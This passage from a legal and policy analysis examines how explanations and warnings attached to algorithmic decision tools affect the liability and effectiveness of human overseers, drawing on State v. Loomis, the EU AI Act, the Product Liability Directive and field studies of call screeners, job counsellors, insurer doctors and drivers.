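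The citation offers weak support for the concern, but later experiments support it and also suggest that urgency is the wrong place for the FDA to draw the line. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on written cases, with no patient waiting, and the clinicians still followed biased predictions, even when the predictions came with explanations. The FDA's examples of urgency also concern the patient's condition, not the hospital's schedule, yet a reviewer with 96 seconds for each decision may have no more chance to examine the basis for a recommendation than a physician in an emergency.

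The main weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns the software's purpose, so a developer does not have to show that professionals who see the explanation catch more errors. An explanation that makes them no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones could therefore help take a product outside device regulation. The professional would then have to review software that the FDA had not examined as a device.

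### What the exemption leaves to the courts

The exemption determines which products the FDA regulates as devices, but not who is liable when an exempt product injures a patient. It could even leave a developer more exposed to liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and a developer whose product is not a device cannot use that defence.

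The fourth criterion could still affect a malpractice trial. A patient's lawyer could point out that the software gave a basis for each recommendation and came with instructions not to rely primarily on the recommendations, and ask why the physician relied on them anyway. The physician could answer that nobody could have reviewed the basis in the time available. If that is true, it also undermines the developer's position, because the developer avoided regulation by presenting the software as reviewable. No appellate decision appears to address how much weight a court should give either argument.

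### The cautions in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on warnings about an algorithm, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerns a judge's sentencing decision. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, which compares offenders with similar people and rates their risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

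Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the tool had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often police had arrested him, and dispute the score with other evidence. He could therefore correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest had counted, which Baum and colleagues would want an explanation to include.

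The court upheld the sentence but restricted future use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and five cautions. The right-hand column of the table lists what a judge could do about each caution.

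| Caution | What a judge could do about it |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores | Give the score less weight, without knowing how much less |
| Scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person | Look for facts that set the defendant apart from the group |
| Some studies raise the question whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often | Very little, since the caution gives no size for the error and a judge may not base a sentence on race |
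| The tool uses a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and updating | Very little, since the error could go in either direction |
| The developer made the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Use it only for related matters, such as the conditions of supervision |

Two of the five cautions therefore give a judge something specific to do. The other three are reasons to doubt the score, but they do not help the judge decide whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

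A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), makes a similar criticism. The caution about minority offenders mentions only "questions", but an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed that analysis. The comment also argues that judges face pressure to use the scores because several states and prominent legal bodies endorse them. It adds that a number can influence a sentence without the judge noticing. It suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting them until more studies have been done.

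In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem" and that its questions about how the tool worked had received few answers. Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

The trial judge had known about some of the limits from the presentence report, but not about the five cautions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Green doubts that such a statement proves much, since people often change their decisions in response to an algorithm without realising it.

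American judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, so the case does not show liability shifting to the overseer. If a score is wrong, the defendant suffers the consequences. But the court counted the trial judge's awareness of the score's limits as a reason to uphold the sentence. In future cases, the written cautions could make a sentence easier to defend on appeal, whether or not they influenced the sentence.

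### Whether judges use cautions and explanations

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases where the researchers knew what the defendants did next. According to the abstract published by Max Planck Law, the cautions changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

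Neither plainer language nor telling participants that the tool's predictions were not very accurate made a real difference to whether they followed its advice. Only a combination of feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings made them clearly less likely to follow it. But they rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

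The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, so the result may not hold for sentencing judges. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises two field studies of real judges, with mixed results. When Virginia introduced risk scores for serious crimes, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which is used in pretrial release decisions, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

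The Virginia judges exercised discretion when they were lenient towards young defendants, but this does not show that they caught errors in the risk assessments. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth calls for a shorter sentence. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments and that criminal justice lacks detailed rules for them.

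Explanations of individual scores have not done much better than general cautions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports a study in which eight judges received counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, for example that the score would have been lower if the defendant had not missed an earlier court date. The judges largely ignored the explanations once they understood that these were hypothetical. Eight judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all of them were used to working without explanations. Still, their reaction was reasonable, because knowing what would have changed a score does not show whether the score is right.

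### Reasonable care with an explanation on the screen

Physicians do not have the immunity that judges have. Under ordinary malpractice law, a patient has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Reasonable care is what a competent physician in the same field would do in similar circumstances, and both sides usually call other physicians to testify about it. Many courts have relied heavily on what physicians customarily do, although following custom does not always protect a physician from liability.

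An explanation arguably raises this standard, because the circumstances include whatever was on the screen. A physician who ignores an abnormal blood result in the patient's file may be negligent, and a court might treat a heat map or a low confidence score similarly. Following professional custom might not excuse the physician. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), ophthalmologists had followed their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Washington Supreme Court still found them negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Other courts have seldom followed that decision, but a patient could use its reasoning against a radiologist who never looked at an explanation that was one click away.

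The comparison also suggests that an explanation raises the standard of care only if it helps users catch errors. The glaucoma test was reliable, so a doctor who used it would probably have found the disease. If radiologists catch no more errors with a heat map than without one, a competent physician would not need to look at it more carefully. The patient would also have trouble proving causation, since closer attention to the map would probably not have revealed the tumour.

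One argument for allowing an unusable explanation as a defence is that it would be unfair for a court to treat a useless explanation as a warning the physician missed. If other radiologists given the same map also had a high miss rate, that would be evidence on both carelessness and causation. The physician may also need such evidence, because mock jurors are much harsher on radiologists who miss something the AI found.

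The physician's duty is to the patient, whatever tool the hospital buys. A radiologist has to read the scan competently with or without AI, and may be careless to rely on advice that cannot be checked. If a useless explanation excused the whole error, a physician could be better off with a bad tool than with none. The patient might then recover nothing, since the developer could argue that it had warned the physician.

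The two positions are compatible if the defence is narrow. The radiologist should be able to cite the useless heat map against a claim that it ought to have alerted them, but not against a claim that a competent radiologist would have recognised the tumour from the scan itself. The radiologist's liability would then be the same as before the hospital bought the tool. The patient could still sue the developer over the design or an inadequate warning, or the hospital over a schedule that made proper review impossible.

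American appellate courts do not seem to have ruled on whether an AI explanation changes the standard of care, or on whether it is a defence that the explanation was useless. Until they do, the answer in each case will depend mainly on expert witnesses. A radiologist relying on the narrow defence will need an expert who can show how other radiologists performed with the same display, but hospitals and developers rarely have a reason to collect that evidence before a lawsuit.

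## European law on informing deployers and overseers

The European Union regulates in advance what an overseer should know, while American courts usually consider what the overseer knew only after someone has sued. The EU's AI Act requires developers to explain high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and requires those organisations to appoint overseers who can act on that information. Parts of the Act support reading these duties as a way to shift fault to the overseer, but other parts give the overseer grounds to blame the employer or the developer. A separate law on defective products keeps developers liable for injuries that an overseer helped to cause.

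### Who owes what to whom

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions for use. These state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could lead to harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They also describe any features that help people interpret the output, such as a heat map.

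The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. It doesn't require an explanation for each output, or a test of whether explanations help. But a regulator could argue that people can't effectively oversee a system if competent people routinely miss its errors.

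The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

| Article | Who owes the duty | A possible breach in the X-ray case |
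|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | The instructions omit that the tool often misses tumours behind the heart |
| 14 | Developer | The radiologist cannot remove the tool's finding from the report |
| 26 | Deployer | The hospital's schedule leaves no time to examine the scan properly |

None of these duties falls on an employee who reviews the output. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", and the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limit that term to developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. However, a deployer can be an individual. A radiologist who buys the tool for their own practice is both deployer and overseer, and personally owes the duties in Article 26.

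The Act does not shield employees either. National rules on negligence, employment and professional discipline still apply to them.

### When the rules apply

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation has been in force since 27 July. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. The X-ray tool would normally belong to this second group.

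Many tools will be exempt for longer, because the rules do not cover a model whose first copy was sold before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Until then, the developer can keep selling new copies. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

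The amendment also requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 whether to limit some duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 13 and 14, but not those in Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce the duties of the X-ray tool's developer under the AI Act without changing the hospital's, provided that overall protection does not fall.

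Employers' general duty to teach staff about AI has also become weaker. They once had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

It is unclear how much training or time an overseer needs. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), noted in its guideline on human oversight that the European standard on the subject was still in development. The Commission must also issue guidelines on all three articles.

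### How instructions could move fault downstream

Suppose the X-ray tool's instructions contain the sentence "The tool sometimes mistakes tumours for pneumonia, so always compare the scan with an earlier one." The hospital has to follow the instructions, so it includes the sentence in its training course. The radiologist attends the course, later accepts the tool's finding of pneumonia without looking for an earlier scan, and misses the tumour.

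When the patient sues, the developer can produce the instructions and the hospital can produce the attendance list, but the radiologist has no similar document. More precise instructions also make it easier to prove that someone ignored them. With the sentence, the patient can start from a written rule that the radiologist broke, whereas she would otherwise need an expert to establish what a careful radiologist should have done.

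Article 14 gives developers some reason to rely on such instructions. It lets them provide for oversight by building features into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Writing "verify every finding" takes much less work than designing a display that makes errors visible. The requirement that people can effectively oversee the system should rule out the most careless reliance on instructions, but only if a regulator or court takes the word "effectively" seriously.

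The rule on automation bias has a similar problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the rule is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They point out that only developers have to make overseers aware of the bias, although psychological research also traces it to people's motivation and to how their organisation works. A developer can put a notice about automation bias on the screen, but can't control how many scans a hospital schedules per hour.

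Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the overseer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. That research, including the test of the Wisconsin cautions, gives little reason to expect that awareness alone will help much. A notice that doesn't help could still be used as evidence that the radiologist knew about the danger, which fits Green's critique of oversight rules.

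The Act requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. A deployer may not act on a match from one of these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for the police if they consider the second check disproportionate.

### What support and authority mean for the overseer

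The downstream argument is weaker if the overseer could not have followed the instructions. Suppose radiologists are instructed to find an earlier scan, which takes five minutes, but the hospital allows only four minutes for each case. The hospital breaches Article 26 by passing on the instruction without the support needed to carry it out. A regulator could fine the hospital, and the radiologist could cite the breach in court. A deployer will also struggle to show that staff had the authority to oversee the system if they need a manager's permission each time they reject an output.

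Article 26 preserves a hospital's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". That lets the hospital choose between hiring another radiologist and sending fewer scans through the tool. It would be odd if the hospital could also use this freedom to justify making the check impossible.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. In the invented case, the patient sues after a year. If the hospital has deleted the logs by then, the radiologist might be unable to prove what the screen showed or how quickly the cases arrived. Laws on medical records may require the hospital to keep the logs for longer.

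Member states can give overseers more protection, because the Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. For example, a union could negotiate a limit on cases per hour and a rule that overseers can't be disciplined for errors they miss when their workload exceeds it.

### Strict liability for defective software

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is one source of such a right. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

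Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Liability is strict, so they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals (explanatory paragraphs), AI developers count as manufacturers.

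A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, but the recitals state that warnings and other information cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning to the physician therefore protects the maker less than it can under the American learned intermediary doctrine. The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse resulting from a machine operator's lapse of concentration. By analogy, a developer should expect tired radiologists to accept some wrong AI findings.

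The patient would have little chance of proving a defect without seeing the developer's records. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the tool was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The tool breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
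- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If the tool is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure in a technically complex case, the patient only has to show that the tool was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

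The second presumption could connect the two laws, because Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to reduce risks to health and safety. If the patient can show that radiologists cannot effectively oversee the tool, for instance because most of them miss the same error, she could argue that the tool breaches a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should presume a defect. No court has ruled on this argument, and she cannot use it until Article 14 applies to the X-ray tool.

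### When the radiologist was careless too

Under Article 13 of the directive (not Article 13 of the AI Act), a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Suppose the patient's damages are €300,000 and a court finds that the tool's defect and the radiologist's carelessness contributed equally. The developer still owes her the full €300,000. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, could reduce the sum.

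This rule protects the patient more than the radiologist. National law determines whether the developer can recover part of the money, perhaps €150,000, from the hospital or the radiologist. The directive forbids contracts that limit what the patient can claim, but not contracts in which a hospital promises to reimburse the developer. The patient can still sue the radiologist or the hospital under national law, but she has less reason to make the radiologist her main target because she no longer needs to prove that anyone was careless to be compensated.

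The larger obstacle is that a wrong output does not prove a defect. The developer could argue that the public expects a diagnostic aid to make some mistakes, because a radiologist checks it. By this argument, the overseer lowers the safety people can expect from the tool. The developer would need good evidence that overseers catch such mistakes, and most of the experiments with explanations suggest that it should not assume this.

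### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Claims against a radiologist or a hospital depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The proposal would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI developers, and presumed causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

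Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who face discrimination by AI, and says they would have found it simpler to sue under the directive. That would have been true if the rejection was fully automatic, but probably not if a person had reviewed it. Recital 15 of the proposal excluded claims in which a person assessed an AI system's advice and then acted on it, on the grounds that the damage could be traced to that person, so proving causation would be no harder than without AI.

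The withdrawal therefore changed little for harms where an overseer had reviewed the AI's output. National fault law would have governed those cases anyway, because the law can treat the overseer's decision as the cause of the harm, which is what worries the critics.

### A recruiter accepts a discriminatory ranking

Suppose that in 2028 a company buys a new AI tool that ranks 200 applicants for a job, and a recruiter invites the top ten to an interview. One well-qualified applicant comes 41st because the tool marked her down for 14 months without work, which she had spent on maternity leave. Her entry includes an accurate explanation, "Main factor: gap in employment." Under EU law, treating a woman less favourably because of maternity leave is sex discrimination.

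Anyone who compared the explanation with her CV would have seen the problem. But the recruiter had no reason to open the entry in 41st place, and checking all 200 entries at two minutes each would have taken nearly seven hours.

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply to the tool. A regulator could ask the developer why the tool treated maternity leave as a gap, and whether the instructions disclosed how it performed for women. It could ask the company whether it had trained the recruiter to check rejected applicants, and whether the recruiter had the time and authority to move someone up the list. Either organisation could be fined, but the recruiter could not. Once the company identifies the discrimination, it must inform the developer immediately and then the authorities, because the Act counts a breach of EU fundamental-rights law as a serious incident.

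The Product Liability Directive offers the applicant almost no remedy. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that are not used for any professional purpose. According to the recitals, discrimination, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Her lost salary is a purely financial loss. If the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to prove that the ranking made the software unsafe, not merely unfair.

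So the rules that help the X-ray patient hold a developer liable do not help this applicant. Her main claim is against the employer under equality law. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring cannot depend on proof of fault, so the company cannot defend itself by blaming the recruiter or the tool. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The stored explanation would help her, since "gap in employment" beside the dates of her leave is strong evidence.

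After paying the applicant, the company might try to recover the money from the developer or the recruiter. The developer could point out that its tool had shown the reason for the low ranking, which would make the recruiter a convenient person to blame. National employment law may limit what the recruiter has to pay. German courts, for example, generally hold that employees owe their employer nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence.

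The explanation could affect which of these applies. A recruiter who read "gap in employment", saw the words "maternity leave" in the CV and still accepted the ranking might fairly be found grossly negligent. But if the same explanation was in the system's records and the company disciplined a recruiter who had never opened the entry, a labour court would have to consider how many entries one person could have read. The recruiter's best defence would be the company's own duty to provide support under Article 26.

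## Records of deployed systems and lawsuits

Court cases and studies of working systems give the critics mixed support. In American health care, patients have mostly sued insurers and state agencies over AI, not clinicians. After two fatal car crashes, by contrast, much of the blame fell on the driver. In studies of overseers at work, one group overrode many wrong scores and another changed almost nothing. The published accounts do not describe these overseers as having an explanation for each output. They show how accountable overseers can be without one, and so provide a baseline for judging what an explanation adds.

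### Whom patients sued

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery*, searched two university databases of US litigation and a public database of reported AI harms. They selected US cases in which a system did something physicians normally do and affected, or could have affected, patient care. The final set has 31 entries, 12 about lawsuits and 19 about reported harms. Mansi and Riedl kept duplicates, and the suits against Humana and UnitedHealth each appear twice, so there are at most ten separate lawsuits.

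| Main defendants | What the plaintiffs complained of |
|---|---|
| State agencies in Arkansas, Idaho, Oregon and West Virginia | An algorithm cut home care or other disability services |
| The insurers UnitedHealth and Humana | An algorithm overrode physicians and ended coverage for elderly patients |
| The insurer Cigna | The company denied claims without a proper medical review |
| Google | A hospital shared patients' data to build a predictive system |

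None of the 31 entries involved a malpractice claim, or a physician suing or being sued over a decision made with AI. Eleven of the 12 lawsuit entries concerned clinical decisions, and in all 11 the party using the system was not a physician. This weakens the idea that clinicians are the usual target.

However, the treating physicians in these cases were not overseers, since they had recommended care and an insurer's or a state's system overruled them. Any overseers worked for the insurer or the state. According to one entry, clinicians at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, worried that their bosses were letting an algorithm override their medical judgement. The patients sued UnitedHealth rather than those clinicians, which is some evidence against a blame shift, but patients who want their coverage back have little reason to sue an insurer's employees.

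The absence of malpractice suits is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mansi and Riedl describe their set as a starting point, not a complete list, and suggest reasons why such suits are missing. In a survey of over 1,200 primary care physicians, only 23% used AI to support clinical decisions. Patients may not know that AI played a part in their care. Hospitals and companies also withdrew most of the poorly performing tools for physicians before anyone sued.

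The databases could also miss cases. A patient whose radiologist overlooked a tumour can sue without mentioning the software, and many malpractice claims end in a confidential settlement. Joshua Sampson's widow sued both a screening company and the clinic's doctors, but her case is not in the set, perhaps because nobody classed the software as AI.

In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), ten physicians discussed an imaginary AI system that recommends drug doses. They feared that they or their colleagues would default to its decision in a busy hospital, and they were unsure how to protect themselves legally. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that physicians order extra tests and refer patients elsewhere to reduce legal risks that they often misjudge. An AI system's explanation could therefore change how physicians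 work by making them feel more at legal risk, even if no court ever used the explanation against them.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each case's risk from 1 to 20. The tool also labels some high-risk cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave one of these uninvestigated.

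The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the tool calculate some scores from wrong data, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. To find out whether workers had followed the wrong scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what the workers had seen and done.

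Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They overrode the label in the other 43%, even though each override needed approval. Since the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, workers must have followed more than 66% of the correct labels, which puts their d' at 0.24 or more. They were clearly better than chance at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

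Workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as the county opened a child welfare case for more than half of the underestimated ones it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

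A score is "wrong" here if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data. The corrected score is still a prediction and could also be inaccurate for the child. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the corrected ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they point to working conditions. Workers had the call itself, the county's full records with the correct family history, and time to look at both. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so later recruits might do worse.

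The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or harmed workers' decisions. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with a long history, a worker could have noticed the fault at once. But workers might have trusted the summary and not opened the records.

### Job counsellors in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the computer added up the points. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile and lost access to most training and employment programmes. About a third of unemployed people were in this group. The ministry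 kept the scoring rules secret until it lost a court case in 2016.

Counsellors could change the computer's profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data in another paper by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. But they had to justify each change in writing, while leaving a profile alone required no justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

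The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December of that year took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Counsellors could still influence the profile through the answers they entered, so it would be wrong to conclude that the computer made 99.42% of the decisions. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" when the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills when it seemed to be personal hygiene. Each choice could change the score without counting as an override.

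HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many counsellors treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. Some people had reason to prefer the third profile, which gave them free health insurance without requiring them to look for work.

In an official evaluation, 44% of Polish job centre staff called the system useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

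### Doctors who signed denials at Cigna

The Cigna lawsuits concern overseers with even less time. Cigna used a system called PxDx to pick out claims for denial, and its staff doctors signed the denials. In one entry in the set Mansi and Riedl analysed, the company is accused of letting doctors reject claims in bulk with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would have taken about 100 hours. Cigna disputed the report's portrayal of PxDx, describing it as a simple way to speed up payments for common, low-cost procedures, and denied that it used AI.

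Nobody can check a medical decision in 1.2 seconds, so an explanation on the screen would have made no difference, whether or not PxDx counts as AI. The patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials. The signatures may still have helped the company by making it look as though a doctor had reviewed each denial.

### Time, authority and other evidence

The three groups of overseers worked under very different conditions.

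| | Allegheny call workers | Polish counsellors | Cigna doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system gave them | A risk score, sometimes with a "mandatory" label | One of three profiles | Claims selected for denial |
| Other evidence | The call and the county's full records | The interview and the person's registration data | Patient files, reportedly unopened |
| Time | Enough to look at the records | 5.2 minutes per interview on average in December 2014 | 1.2 seconds per claim on average, as reported |
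| Authority to override | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for "mandatory" cases | Yes, with a written justification | Yes, at least formally |
| What they did | Overrode 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels | Changed 0.58% of profiles | Signed denials in bulk |

The comparison cannot isolate a cause, because the tasks differ and researchers could identify wrong outputs only in the Allegheny study. But the Allegheny workers overrode a third of all mandatory labels even though they needed approval to do so, so paperwork alone probably does not explain why the Polish counsellors changed so few profiles. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped the counsellors' oversight.

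Access to evidence seems to matter only if overseers have time to use it. The Polish counsellors met unemployed people in person, which arguably gave them better evidence than a phone call would, but they had only a few minutes for the whole questionnaire. The Cigna doctors could presumably have opened the files. An explanation cannot replace that time, although one that was quick to check might help overseers use it better.

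### Two drivers

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the health-care lawsuits do. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, being distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

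Uber paid compensation to the victim's family in a settlement soon after the crash. In 2019 prosecutors decided that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide the following year. The only criminal conviction came in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

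A Florida jury divided responsibility differently in the *Benavides* case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

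In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of about $42.6 million for its share of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Both drivers had a duty to watch the road, and neglecting it was enough to make them responsible. Neither case depended on an explanation of the car's behaviour. Operators can therefore be blamed without any explanation, so these cases cannot show whether an explanation adds to the blame.

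### What an override rate can show

During ordinary work, a deployer could collect the records that would reveal a blame shift. European data protection law gives it a reason to collect some of them. The law restricts significant decisions that are fully automated, and an organisation cannot avoid the restriction by adding a person who merely approves the output. Official guidance quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but nobody has yet fully defined what that means.

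The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change. If two hospitals each review 10,000 AI outputs and reject or change 100 of them, both have an override rate of 1%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 80 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
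| Errors missed | 20 | 950 |

A hospital with an accurate tool and alert overseers can have the same low override rate as a hospital with a poor tool that hardly anyone checks, because the rate does not include the number of wrong outputs. A low rate can also mean that overriding takes too much work, or that staff change the result by other means, as some Polish counsellors did. A high rate does not prove that oversight works either, since overseers may be overriding correct outputs.

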